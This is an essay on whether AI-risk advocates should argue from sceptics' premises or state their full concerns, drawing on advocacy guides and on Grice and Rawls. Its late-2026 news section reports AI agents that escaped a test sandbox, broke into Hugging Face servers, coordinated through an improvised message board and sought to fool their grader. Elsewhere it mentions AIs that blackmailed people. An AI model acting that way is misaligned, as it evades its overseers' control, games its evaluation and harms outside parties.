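# Arguing with people who dismiss AI risk: whether to start from their premises or avoid seeming to endorse them

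## The choice an advocate faces when a listener dismisses AI risk

AI risk here means the risk that advanced artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe, up to human extinction or the permanent loss of human control. Advocates argue in public that this risk deserves serious action. Sceptics think it is negligible, too far off to matter, or a distraction from other problems. Some sceptics examined the case closely before rejecting it, while others dismiss it without weighing it. An advocate talking to a sceptic can start from what he already believes, which may get her a hearing but may also leave him thinking that she agrees with him. If she states her own view in full instead, he may stop listening.

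Suppose a listener says that AI is just hype, while the advocate privately thinks there is a real chance that AI kills everyone within a few decades. She has at least four replies. She can say that even if it is hype, companies are already doing harm by using badly tested systems. She can say that and add that she expects far worse. She can deny that it is hype and give her reasons. Or she can let the remark go and talk about something he does worry about, such as his daughter's job prospects or the rise in fraud.

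### What each reply grants

With the bare "even if" reply, the speaker argues from the listener's premises, drawing a conclusion from what the listener believes, whether or not the speaker believes it. This is legitimate. If a testing rule makes sense whether AI is overrated or dangerous, the two of them can agree on the rule and leave the question of hype open. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now runs a research nonprofit called the AI Futures Project, argued this way in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. He complained that a corner store has to get through a lot of safety bureaucracy to sell him a hot sandwich, while OpenAI can run a swarm of thousands of AI agents without a licence or any oversight. A listener can see his point without having an opinion about superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human).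 Kokotajlo's organisation holds a much stronger view than this comparison suggests. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) speaks for the group in calling for a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible.

"Even if it is hype" also contains a concession. People concede a point either because they believe it or only for the sake of argument. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at the AI company Anthropic on getting AI systems to do what their makers intend, made a concession he believes when he wrote in September 2026 that he thinks the risk from present models is low. A sceptic who hears it learns Hubinger's actual opinion, and the two of them agree on the point. The advocate who says "even if it is hype" grants the hype only for the sake of argument. If the listener takes her to mean it, he is misled about what she thinks, which can't happen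 when the speaker believes the concession.

Her second reply guards against this with a disclaimer, a statement that the speaker does not hold the premise she is arguing from. Senator Bernie Sanders came close to making one on 2 December 2026, in a Senate speech calling for a ban on superintelligence. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) reports that he allowed that the experts' fears may all be misplaced and said he would "rather be safe than sorry". Anyone who heard the whole speech would have known he was worried, because he also spoke of a "real possibility" that AI escapes human control and threatens humanity's existence.

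Talking about jobs or fraud is reframing only if it presents the same issue or policy through values or concerns the audience already has. An advocate who wants companies to test their models before release is reframing when she defends the testing rule as protection against fraud. If she ends up arguing for longer sentences for fraudsters, she has changed the subject, and winning that argument will do little to get models tested. Sanders's speech contains both. In Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026), he compares AI to an unsafe toy and to a restaurant that makes its customers sick, which presents the control of dangerous AI as ordinary product safety. He also lists jobs, privacy and the well-being of children, which are separate problems with partly separate remedies.

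### Belief, policy and trust

The best reply depends on what the advocate wants. She may want to change the listener's belief about the risk, to win his support for a policy whatever he believes, or to keep his trust so that he takes her seriously next time. People who discuss how to persuade sceptics often don't distinguish these goals, but a reply that serves one can damage another.

The reply "even if it is hype" looks like a strong way to win a listener's support for a policy, but it doesn't change his mind about AI. He can back the testing rule and remain as sure as ever that AI is hype, perhaps surer, because a worried person has apparently just granted it. The reply also works only for policies that make sense on both his view and the advocate's. Sanders's bill would ban superintelligent systems and pause work on other advanced ones until new safety rules exist. Someone who thinks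 superintelligence is a fantasy has little reason to want that, since he would see nothing to ban and the pause has drawbacks. An advocate whose real goal is a measure like this will eventually have to argue about the premise.

The listener who enjoyed the point about sandwiches may later learn that the advocate expects human extinction, and trust her less because he feels she was handling him. Whether people do react this way is an empirical question, and some listeners might not mind. The disclaimer helps protect against this loss of trust, but it also brings back the claim he dismissed.

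Disputing the premise is the only one of the four replies that tries to give the listener reasons for a different belief about hype, but it is also the most likely to end the conversation. Talking about fraud and jobs, which already concern many sceptics, keeps the conversation going. But some sceptics think that attention is scarce and that advocates have been wasting it. The British magazine Prospect quotes Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, warning that regulation built around "a future fantasy" gives up on governing the technology we have. If Stilgoe is right, an advocate who starts with fraud and steers towards extinction leaves the listener with worse priorities than he had before. The advocate would think the same of anyone who steered him back towards fraud.

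### The argument in late 2026

The exchange about hype can now draw on plenty of recent news. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into computer systems, with some of their usual safeguards lifted. The models ran as agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, in an environment meant to keep them off the open internet. SC Media's *Hugging Face ‘attacker’ revealed to be OpenAI agents that escaped testing sandbox* describes how they escaped through a previously unknown flaw in the software that let them download code packages. They then targeted Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, as a possible source of the test's answers.

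According to OpenAI's technical report, as cited by Avcioglu (2026) in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines between 11 and 13 July, took full control of at least one computer there and downloaded four private code repositories. They coordinated through a message board they improvised from an internal package-management system. OpenAI said the incident touched none of its own customers' data, and called it a "warning shot". Outside investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, later put the number of agents cheating together at around 1,200, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). In that account, the break-in was part of the agents' research into how to fool the automated grader, a somewhat different motive from the theft of answers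 that OpenAI first described.

People who accept all these facts still disagree about what they mean. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that compared with the incidents of six months earlier, this felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. Eric Brandwine, an engineer at Amazon, told SC Media that the episode had less to do with models "going rogue" than with the infrastructure and controls around them. His reading suits an advocate's "even if" argument, because the controls did fail and he wants stronger ones. But it gives no reason to expect worse from more capable agents, which is the main point of disagreement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, addresses that point in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He grants that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, then says that a more capable swarm, as badly misaligned as this one, could have caused a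 catastrophe. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the whole internet, a forecast that July's events can't confirm. Because he believes what he concedes and states his larger fear right after it, a reader can tell where he stands.

His essay followed a more public warning. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, noted that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they are under, but did not call it fake. Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct, that he personally put the chance of AI killing all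 humans within a decade above 10%, and that Anthropic had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. In the same reply, he called the risk from present models low.

Much of the first public reaction was about these people's motives for speaking. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argued from the left that insiders who say their product could end humanity are also saying that their work is supremely important and needs enormous investment. *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026), written for a British campaign against AI's everyday harms, called the warnings "criti-hype", self-criticism that doubles as promotion, and complained that Coxon had offered no evidence. Other critics discounted the warnings because many of the worried belong to an odd Californian subculture. Singal rightly objects to this in *Will AI Kill You?*, since belonging to that subculture has no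 bearing on whether they are right.

The newsletter Big Technology called the lab employees' percentages guesswork with a number attached, but it also denied that the warnings were marketing, since they invite pauses and hearings just when the companies need growth to justify their valuations. That argument seems good for Coxon, who said he was leaving the industry, although the newsletter adds that whistleblowers can make a career of it. It is weaker for a chief executive. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, and eleven days later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out principles for AI legislation and the steps Anthropic had taken on its own. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*, the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and would wait 14 days before using any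 new advanced model to help build a successor. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* pointed out that nobody outside the company can check the original date or the new one. But the post concedes that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, where false statements carry legal risk, and therefore accepts that there was some delay. HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) expressed suspicion from the right, treating the proposals as a bid to hand regulation to Anthropic's friends.

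None of this settles whether the warnings are true, because a person can profit from saying something true. It does make the advocate's choice harder. If she states her fears in full, a listener who suspects a sales pitch will hear more of it. But Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduces posts in which Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers tone down their words in the press "to sound sensible" and admit to fear in private. If this one man's testimony is accurate, some of the people best placed to inform the public have been softening what they say for effect. An advocate who says "even if" as a tactic does the same on a smaller scale.

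### If the sceptics are partly right

Informed people disagree widely about the size of the risk. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20%, a figure that Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* repeats. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small; Lifland replies that this would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, rejects the prediction of human extinction by 2030 and finds Coxon partly right and partly speculating, but insists that AI is already doing harm. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* is sceptical of putting a probability on doom, yet accepts that software does not need a will of its own "to do terrible damage", so a sceptic of this kind already shares some of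 an advocate's premises.

If Marcus is roughly right, an advocate who says "even if it is hype, these systems already do harm" tells her listener something true and useful. Adding that she doesn't believe it is hype would pass on a sincere mistake, and disputing the premise outright would focus the listener on that mistake and perhaps keep him from hearing the true part. If Hubinger is right instead, a listener who hears only the "even if" argument supports a testing rule but comes away reassured when he has reason to be alarmed. The advocate cannot choose her reply by assuming she is right, because she may be wrong, and a listener who knows what she really thinks is better able to correct her.

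Campaigners who don't fear extinction can face the same problem. Giella reports a Politico poll in which about two in three Americans saw at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. A campaigner who cares about copyright and data centres, and finds talk of extinction silly, will therefore meet many listeners who fear it. He could tell them that if AI might kill us all, they should want AI companies regulated. He would then be arguing from a premise he thinks false, to people who may take him for an ally, and he would owe them the same candour that an advocate who fears extinction owes someone who says AI is just hype.

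## What AI safety advocates have advised one another to say

Advocates have advised one another about these conversations for years, mostly in guides and blog posts. Hardly any of the advice is based on tests. Writers draw on their experience of dinners, meetings and arguments with friends, and each tends to have one kind of listener in mind. An approach that works on a cousin who has never thought about AI may go badly with a senator's staff, so it helps to know which listener each writer was picturing.

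### Starting where the audience is

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, offers advice in *How to discuss AI Risks* on talking with ordinary people who are new to the subject. It advises speakers to begin with what everybody wants from technology, such as cars that don't blow up and medicines without unexpected side effects. They can then point to things that have already gone wrong, such as deepfake frauds that tricked executives and AIs that blackmailed people despite safety training. After that, the Center thinks, it is easy to raise the point that future systems will be far more capable. It also advises speakers to listen before they talk, because the other person's worries may lead to their own. Someone afraid of unemployment may really fear losing control over their life, and advocates fear something similar for humanity as a whole.

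The advocate still makes her full case without hiding anything, but only after the listener has described his own worries. The main reason for this order is that people shut down when someone treats them as a potential convert, and a listener who has just described his worries is less likely to feel like one. The Center advises her to say "human extinction" rather than "existential risk", since newcomers understand it, and summarizes the case in two sentences: many experts believe we will soon create AIs far smarter and more powerful than humans, and there is a good chance we won't be able to control them.

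This advice is weakest where it assumes that the step from present harms to loss of control is small. A listener can be appalled by deepfake fraud and see no reason to think that AI will escape human control, because in a fraud the software does what the fraudster wants. The blackmail cases are better evidence about control, but a sceptic will want to know how the researchers set them up. An advocate who opens with fraud still has to make the harder argument about control, though the listener may be friendlier by then.

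Transformer's article *The AI safety movement needs normies* (spring 2026) extends this approach to voters outside the AI world, the "normies" of the title. Alex McCoy, of the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that AI safety can't match the industry's money and influence unless it allies with groups that have power of their own. Leading the Future, a network of pro-AI political funds, has reported raising more than $75 million, while a March protest in San Francisco against the AI race drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. The potential allies turn out over jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, says that extinction is his primary concern but that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination".

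In a 2025 poll by the Seismic Foundation, existential risk ranked last among the public's AI concerns in every demographic group. The article cites this as a reason to join a coalition. The result is compatible with the widespread fear of extinction in the Politico poll, since people can believe in a danger and still worry more about their jobs.

Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, expects a movement that takes up everyone's concerns to drop the one that should be central. The demands that rally a crowd, such as a halt to new data centres, don't necessarily make good policy. He thinks advocates have two strong assets, the credibility of experts and a vague public preference for regulation, and that a badly run popular movement could ruin both. McCoy replies that Congress will legislate on AI regardless, and that whoever has organised by then will shape the law. They could both be right,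 since McCoy is talking about how advocates gain influence and Leicht about what they will still be asking for once they have it.

McCoy also calls the issues that draw crowds symptoms of a single disease, unaccountable billionaires gathering power without guardrails. Many people will agree with him, but advocates have a somewhat different danger in mind. They worry that someone will build a superintelligence without knowing how to control it, which could go wrong even if the builders were accountable public officials. People who joined the movement because of the billionaires might be satisfied if someone else owned the technology.

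### Stating the full concern

Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, of the AI company Conjecture, wrote *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023) for AI safety researchers, their funders and the staff of AI companies. They had met many people who privately thought that in a saner world all progress towards AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at most mental work) would stop. In public these people backed something milder, because a stop seemed infeasible and they wanted to be taken seriously. Leahy and Alfour call this lying. They define a liar as anyone who hides a belief in a way that predictably leads people to believe false things, whatever the motive. A follow-up essay, *On Lies and Liars*, explicitly includes omission and misdirection, but excuses some cases, such as misleading a murderer to protect a friend. Whether misleading people without saying anything false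 counts as lying is an old philosophical question, but the practical complaint doesn't depend on the answer.

Leahy and Alfour complain that one person's caution makes it harder for everyone else to speak up. When they called for a stop, people repeatedly told them that most of those in AI safety disagreed. If many of those people agreed in private, their silence made the view look more extreme than it was, which gave others a reason to keep quiet too. Leahy and Alfour argue that insiders who feel constrained by the Overton window, the range of positions that count as respectable, help keep it from moving.

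Their main example was the responsible scaling policy, a company's promise to tie the development of stronger models to safety measures. They singled out Paul Christiano, a researcher associated with these policies, who answered that he had never hidden his views about the dangers or the advantages of going more slowly. Another commenter objected that many of the accused didn't hold the belief they were accused of hiding. These people thought good policies, enforced by a regulator, could greatly reduce the risk, and that designing a pause that would do better was a hard technical problem. People can also be frank about the risk without calling for a pause. One commenter compared this to climate change, where scientists helped by saying that the danger was real, but pressure on them to endorse shrinking the economy did harm.

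Eli Tyre's comment on *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* comes closest to addressing the choice advocates face with sceptics. From talking to people in AI policy, he had the impression that many feared an AI takeover more than AI-designed bioweapons, but spoke to government about bioweapons because that concern was easier to defend. He doesn't call this lying, because they do believe bioweapons are a danger and nobody in politics volunteers every opinion. He thinks they would be lying if someone asked them directly about takeover and they implied the risk was lower than they believed. He is still troubled that the officials who could act may never hear the warning about takeover.

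Tyre also explains why policy people are so careful. If inexperienced advocates embarrass themselves in front of congressional staff, the staff may remember the proposal itself as foolish, which would put a better-prepared group at a disadvantage when it brings the proposal back six months later. He believes this happens, and he grants that the people he criticises know Washington far better than he does.

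The commenters went on to argue about an answer that Jason Matheny, then head of the RAND Corporation, gave at a Senate hearing. When a senator asked what risk AGI posed and how likely it was to matter soon, Matheny began with "I don't know" and moved on to audits and the supply of computing power. One commenter, who believed that Matheny was much more worried than he sounded, thought the answer was misleading. Others thought it was a stretch to call it a lie, or took him to be talking about timing. A speaker might say "I don't know" out of honest uncertainty about timing or to evade a question about extinction.

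The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley drew up a strategy for communicating with outsiders (MIRI, 2024). Gretta Duleba, MIRI's communications manager (*June 2024 Newsletter*, 2024), names policymakers and their staff as the main audience. She also wants to reach the advisers they trust, especially those with national security experience, and the general public. Technical people matter to her because only they can hold MIRI's arguments to a high standard.

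Duleba is blunt because MIRI wants a worldwide shutdown of the most advanced AI development. Policymakers mostly deal in compromise, and she expects the usual process to weaken any ordinary safety bill until it is useless. She thinks they will pass a strong enough law only if they come to understand that misaligned superhuman AI would kill everyone, including their own children. She accepts that some people will discount MIRI or stop inviting it for a while. An advocate who wants a testing rule needs much less from a legislator and has less reason to take that risk. Duleba also observes that plenty of other organisations already build coalitions and use softer words, so there is room for MIRI to be more candid. This is a good reason for some advocates to be blunt, but it would no longer apply if they all were.

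MIRI's president, Nate Soares, has made the same case to people who work in policy. His *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) describes a dinner with an elected official where he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest claim any of them made was that future AIs might help Iranians build nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence might wipe humanity out, and that this could start in as little as three years.

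His other evidence is the response to his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He recalls approaching seven national security professionals, of whom five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. But he reports that the celebrities they wrote to cold seldom answered, and that most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment. So people willing to respond reacted well to candour, as did an official who was already alarmed. That is useful to a policy adviser who is afraid of sounding mad, but it is weak evidence of how someone who thinks AI is hype would react.

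Soares also discusses SB 1047, a California bill that more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A friend of Soares who had helped write the bill concluded that it had been slightly too controversial, while Soares concluded that it had been too timid. He argues that people who really believed everyone might die wouldn't ask for annual reports, so politicians took the bill for ordinary regulation of a young industry. He concedes that he and his friend each found their own view confirmed, so the episode can't show which of them is right. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the research group Redwood Research, replied that a tougher bill would have been easier to attack, and asked whom it would have won over. Their disagreement is partly about the bill's purpose, since Soares then recalled, with a warning about hindsight,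 that at the time he had expected a franker bill to be less likely to pass but better for the wider conversation.

In the same discussion, Soares says that an advocate who thinks the danger is substantial should not tell people it deserves attention even if the chance is very small. Another commenter had warned that people constantly hear that pitch about all sorts of things and have learnt to ignore it. But Soares is willing to work with people who disagree with him. In a footnote, he suggests telling a senator what one believes, adding that the senator doesn't have to agree, and offering to cooperate in the meantime wherever their interests overlap. This is very close to arguing from shared premises with a disclaimer. By courage he means saying what one thinks the real problem is, which a person can do politely.

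### Adapting the explanation without asserting anything false

*How to be convincing when talking to people about existential threat from AI* (Samin, 2025) covers one-to-one conversations with anyone from an Uber driver to a diplomat. Mikhail Samin advises the advocate to assume that the other person is intelligent and is missing some fact or inference, to work out what it is, and to explain it in a way that suits his background. If she notices that she is going round in circles, she should stop and ask what she has misunderstood about him.

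Samin holds that an advocate may use only arguments she believes are valid. She has to say when she is unsure or relying on experts, and take back anything that turns out not to be quite right. His reasons are practical as well as moral. He thinks advocates would lose a contest of misleading arguments because the other side has far more resources to spend on making them.

Following this advice, an advocate whose listener says that AI is just hype would find out what he means before agreeing or disagreeing. He may mean that companies exaggerate what they sell, which she may well believe herself, or that machines will never outthink people, which she doesn't believe. If he means that companies exaggerate, she can sincerely concede the point and go on to discuss future systems.

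This works less well with a sceptic who isn't missing anything. A driver who has never followed the subject may well lack some important fact, but a researcher may have read all the arguments and found them weak. Samin gives the advocate several ways to discover that she is wrong about the listener, but hardly any to discover that she is wrong about AI. *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, reports that laypeople were surprisingly easy to persuade and machine-learning experts surprisingly hard. The writer often grew more forceful with the experts and got terrible results. In a calmer talk with a friend who had worked at the AI company DeepMind, the writer learned that they disagreed mainly about timing, a difference that no single missing fact would have resolved. The friend's estimate was around 30 years and maybe never, and he expected solutions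 to become clearer as the problem got closer.

The method also needs a live listener. A newspaper columnist can't watch the reader's face and has to guess the reader's objection. Samin bases his claim that the method works on his own impression that he is pretty good at it.

### How much of this is about different audiences

Some of this disagreement arises because the advice concerns different audiences. The Center for AI Safety worries that newcomers will feel lectured, while Soares worries that officials will hear only a mild version of the concerns from the people they rely on for warnings. An advocate could follow both sets of advice. Leahy and Alfour mostly object to what insiders conceal from the public and from each other, which has little to do with how best to open a conversation with a sceptic.

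But audiences overlap. Officials read newspapers, and a journalist can compare what an organisation tells parents with what it tells the Senate. *On Lies and Liars* treats a person who says different things to different people as someone to distrust. Using different examples for different listeners seems harmless by this standard, because nobody who compared notes would feel cheated. They would rightly feel cheated if an advocate told parents that the danger was modest and told donors that it was the thing most likely to kill them.

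The remaining disagreement is about advocates who never bring up extinction. The Center's guide and Samin's both get to it within the conversation. Sherman's side roads might not, and the bioweapon briefings that bother Tyre don't. A campaign on jobs can run for years, and someone has to decide when to raise extinction.

### Allies with bad arguments

An advocate faces a different difficulty with people who already want what she wants. Suppose she wants AI development to slow down, and a neighbour at a public meeting agrees because data centres use so much water. She has looked into it and thinks the figure he gives is wildly exaggerated. She can correct him or let it pass.

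She has some reason to let the neighbour's complaint about water pass. Successful movements include people with very different values, and her time might be better spent on someone who opposes the policy. But if she nods along, she gives a false impression of her view, with less excuse than the advocate who says "even if it is hype", because she hasn't said "even if". His reason will also matter later. If a company installs a cooling system that uses less water, he will have no reason left to object, but her own objection will be unchanged. If she generally likes new technology, and thinks that weak objections have held back things like housing and nuclear power, she may not want to encourage another one.

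Soares also warns that advocates who talk about lesser issues can make enemies of people who agree with them about the gravest danger but not about those issues. A free-market conservative who fears superintelligence may want nothing to do with a campaign against data centres.

She should probably correct the figure while telling the neighbour that she also wants things to slow down. This is easy between neighbours but harder for a coalition's spokesperson, whose public correction of a partner may become the next day's news. The spokesperson might reasonably raise the error with the partner in private first, and can still decline to repeat the figure.

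### "AI risk is like Terminator"

Advocates had an earlier version of this argument about *The Terminator*, a film in which a military computer called Skynet becomes self-aware and sets out to exterminate humanity. For years they told the public that their concern was nothing like it. *AI risk summary published in "The Conversation"* gives general readers the standard line that the real risks "in no way resemble" the popular image of the Terminator, because the android is strong and armoured but lacks extreme intelligence.

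skluug (2022), in *AI risk is like Terminator; stop saying it's not*, wanted advocates to drop this line when they talk to the press and the public. The pseudonymous author took as an example a 2021 podcast on which the writer Matt Yglesias asked the journalist Kelsey Piper whether the Terminator scenario was for real. Piper said that AI risk didn't look much like it, and that robots with a deep loathing for humanity were ridiculous. skluug would have said yes, apart from the time travel. People may build an AI more powerful than themselves, and it may not share their goals. Nor does Skynet act from loathing. It fights back when its operators panic and try to pull the plug, which is roughly what advocates fear, namely an AI that gets rid of people because they could interfere with its aims.

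The essay calls it fundamentally dishonest to deny that AI risk resembles *The Terminator* merely because the film sounds silly. It also predicts that the denial will fail, because an advocate who then describes machines wiping out humanity will leave her audience wondering whether they have misunderstood her or she is being evasive.

How well a Terminator comparison works depends on what the listener remembers of the films. In Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies*, Yglesias concedes that people who saw them once, long ago, mostly recall Arnold Schwarzenegger as a time-travelling android who gets into fights. To them, "yes, like Terminator" suggests robot soldiers whom humans can beat, while many advocates expect that a superintelligence would win without a fair fight. Sceptics also use the films: Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* mentions Skynet while dismissing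 takeover as a misunderstanding of AI that distracts from likelier risks. An official who leans towards that view and has only five minutes may stop listening when an advocate mentions Terminator.

So either a plain yes or a plain no can leave the listener with a false belief. The advocate can instead say that the androids are fiction but that she does worry about a computer resisting an attempt to switch it off. That answer is hardly longer, and the listener learns what she thinks.

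### Apocalyptic language and violence

In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Abrams (2026), in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, reports that the suspect, Daniel Moreno-Gama, had earlier told a podcast that AI would probably end the human race. Writing mainly for the leaders of AI companies, Abrams argues that people who believe the end is near will tolerate more risk and support more extreme acts, so talk of doom from industry leaders may push a few people towards violence. Abrams compares Moreno-Gama with the Zizians, a cult-like group linked to six deaths whose leader came to see AI as a threat to humanity, and with Ted Kaczynski, whose bombing campaign against modern technology lasted nearly 20 years.

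These cases show that some violent people have held beliefs of this kind, but not how much the language raised the danger, because Abrams starts from the attackers and doesn't count the many people who heard the same warnings and hurt nobody. Transformer gives the climate movement as a counterexample, since it spent decades telling the public about existential stakes without a matching rise in attacks on oil executives. Transformer also suggests that organised politics gives angry people something better to do, and that if advocates go quiet, people will still be angry but won't have that alternative. Climate is an imperfect comparison, since climate campaigners seldom say that everyone may be dead within a few years. But Transformer also noticed that the people cheering the attack online were mostly outside the AI world, while those inside were quick to condemn it. Softer talk of extinction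 would do little about the resentment of the people who cheered.

Incitement is easier to rule out. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with Sherman a little over two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to walk to the labs and burn them down. He later said that he regretted the words and had meant that the public would want the work shut down. An advocate can say that AI may kill everyone without recommending violence, and can add that violence is wrong.

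Abrams agrees that AI leaders must be open about the risks and asks them to rely on facts rather than fear. That is reasonable advice for anyone who tends to exaggerate, but it is less help to someone like Anthropic's Evan Hubinger, whose estimate of the risk sounds apocalyptic even when he states it calmly. If he kept it to himself, legislators would make decisions about his company without knowing what one of its senior researchers expects.

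## When arguing from someone else's premises misleads

An advocate who says "even if AI is hype, companies should test it properly" may believe every word. Philosophers have explained in some detail how a person can reason well, say only true things and still leave someone with a false belief. Their examples come mostly from religion, politics and hate speech, but they apply fairly well to the advocate's argument.

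### What the argument proves

In modern textbooks an *argumentum ad hominem* is a personal attack, but when John Locke described it in 1689, it meant pressing a man "with consequences drawn from his own principles or concessions". Hitchcock, in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, traces the idea to Aristotle, who distinguished an absolute proof from a proof relative to a particular person. Galileo used the phrase for arguments from premises that his opponent accepted and he did not.

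Suppose a listener believes that AI is hype, and an advocate replies that the companies must then be misleading their investors, so he should want regulators to audit their promises. Hitchcock explains that the listener now has to accept the conclusion, take back the premise or challenge the inference. But the advocate has shown only that the listener's beliefs commit him to wanting an audit. She thinks the premise is false, so the argument gives her no reason to want one herself. Hitchcock considers this a legitimate way to argue, though of "limited probative value", and says the mistake is to present it as an absolute proof. Locke was stricter, observing that showing someone he is wrong doesn't show that you are right. He thought we learn something only from arguments that rest on evidence about the matter itself.

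Many "even if" arguments are better than this. "Even if it is hype, badly tested systems already do harm" doesn't depend on AI being hype, and if the testing rule makes sense either way, the advocate's argument holds on her own premises as well as his. The investor argument works only if AI is hype, so if she later convinces him that AI is extremely powerful, she will have removed his reason for wanting the audit.

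The nineteenth-century logician Richard Whately extended the idea to what people do. In his example, a hunter accused of cruelty to hares asks his accusers why they eat meat. An advocate could similarly ask a man who calls AI hype why he has invested his savings in AI companies. He should answer her, but he may have a good reason, such as expecting other investors to stay excited for another year. Either way, his investments are poor evidence of what AI can do.

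### Rawls's demand for openness

The political philosopher John Rawls called this way of arguing "conjecture". In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, Rawls (1997) asked how citizens with different religions and philosophies could agree on fair political principles. He thought they should normally justify laws to one another from premises they accept themselves and think others could reasonably accept. In conjecture, they argue instead from what they believe, or guess, are other people's basic doctrines, and try to show those people that their doctrines allow them to endorse fair political principles. For example, an atheist might argue from a neighbour's scriptures that the neighbour's faith allows religious freedom.

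Rawls insisted that conjecture be "sincere and not manipulative". The speaker must openly explain what she is doing and say that she does not assert the premises. He saw the purpose as clearing up a misunderstanding by the listener, and perhaps by the speaker too.

The bare "even if" reply doesn't meet this standard. The listener may suspect that the advocate doesn't share the premise, but he isn't told that she rejects it or why she is arguing from it. She would meet the standard by saying, "I don't think it's hype, and I'm much more worried than you are, but I think you have your own reasons to want this rule."

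Rawls was writing about doctrines that people build their lives around, while the belief that AI is hype is closer to a forecast. I think openness matters at least as much for forecasts.

Listeners who don't know a speaker's views may mistake a premise she borrows for one she holds. A believer who hears a known atheist quote scripture won't usually think the atheist has converted, but nobody can tell what a person expects from AI by looking at her.

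In *The Ethics of Reasoning from Conjecture*, Schwartzman (2012) develops Rawls's idea as a way of reasoning with citizens who don't yet accept Rawls's ideal of public argument, and defends it against objections about insincerity, cultural imperialism and the speaker's authority to interpret other people's beliefs. Each objection has a counterpart in arguments about AI.

A disclaimer deals with much of the worry about insincerity, but an advocate can honestly disown a premise and still offer an inference from it that she knows is bad. The charge of imperialism would arise if someone from a Californian research institute told a Baptist congregation what their faith requires of AI law. She might be right and still sound presumptuous. She may also lack the authority to interpret a sceptic because she has misunderstood what he means by hype, and so may argue from a premise that neither of them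 holds. Rawls's openness helps here, because a listener who hears "as I understand it, you think this will never amount to much" can correct her.

### What the listener takes her to mean

An implicature is what a hearer reasonably takes a speaker to mean beyond the literal words. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, explained that hearers work it out by assuming that speakers are cooperating, and so give as much information as the conversation's purpose requires, say what they believe and have evidence for, keep to the point and speak clearly. When a driver says that he is out of petrol and a passer-by answers that there is a garage round the corner, the driver gathers that it may well be open, since otherwise the remark would be irrelevant. If the passer-by knows that the garage is shut, he has misled the driver by saying something true.

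An advocate who says "even if it is hype" hasn't said that AI is hype, as she would have with "even though it is hype." She misleads her listener mainly by what she leaves out. They are discussing whether AI is worth worrying about, so he expects her to mention her most serious worry. When she says only that companies test their products badly, he concludes that she doesn't think AI might kill everyone. He may well gather from "even if" that she disagrees with him a little about the hype, but he won't guess how much.

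Grice's best-known example is a teacher's reference for a student who wants a job in philosophy. The letter praises the student's English and regular attendance and says nothing else, so the reader infers, as the teacher intends, that the student is no good at philosophy. The advocate also says less than she knows, but she would prefer the listener not to notice the omission. Grice distinguishes breaking a rule of conversation openly, as the teacher does, from breaking it quietly, which he says is liable to mislead. The advocate can give a reassuring impression without setting out to, because on Grice's account a speaker can implicate something she is merely willing to let the hearer think.

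A speaker can cancel an implicature by adding a disclaimer, but the disclaimer may leave other wrong impressions in place. "Though I don't think it is hype" removes the suggestion that she agrees with her listener, but he could still suppose that she finds AI impressive and mildly risky. If she wants him to know that she fears extinction, she has to say so.

She can also openly decline to give her view. Grice's example is "I cannot say more; my lips are sealed". An advocate might say, "I have strong views on whether it's hype, but let's leave them aside for now." The listener doesn't learn what her views are, but he knows she has them and can ask about them. This may suit someone who speaks for a coalition whose members disagree about extinction.

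Sometimes a speaker says little because she doesn't know more. In another of Grice's examples, a man is asked where a friend lives and answers "somewhere in the South of France", and his hearer infers that he doesn't know the town. An advocate who has no good estimate of the risk can say so without misleading anyone, as long as she isn't using her uncertainty to hide that she is frightened.

### How an assumption becomes shared

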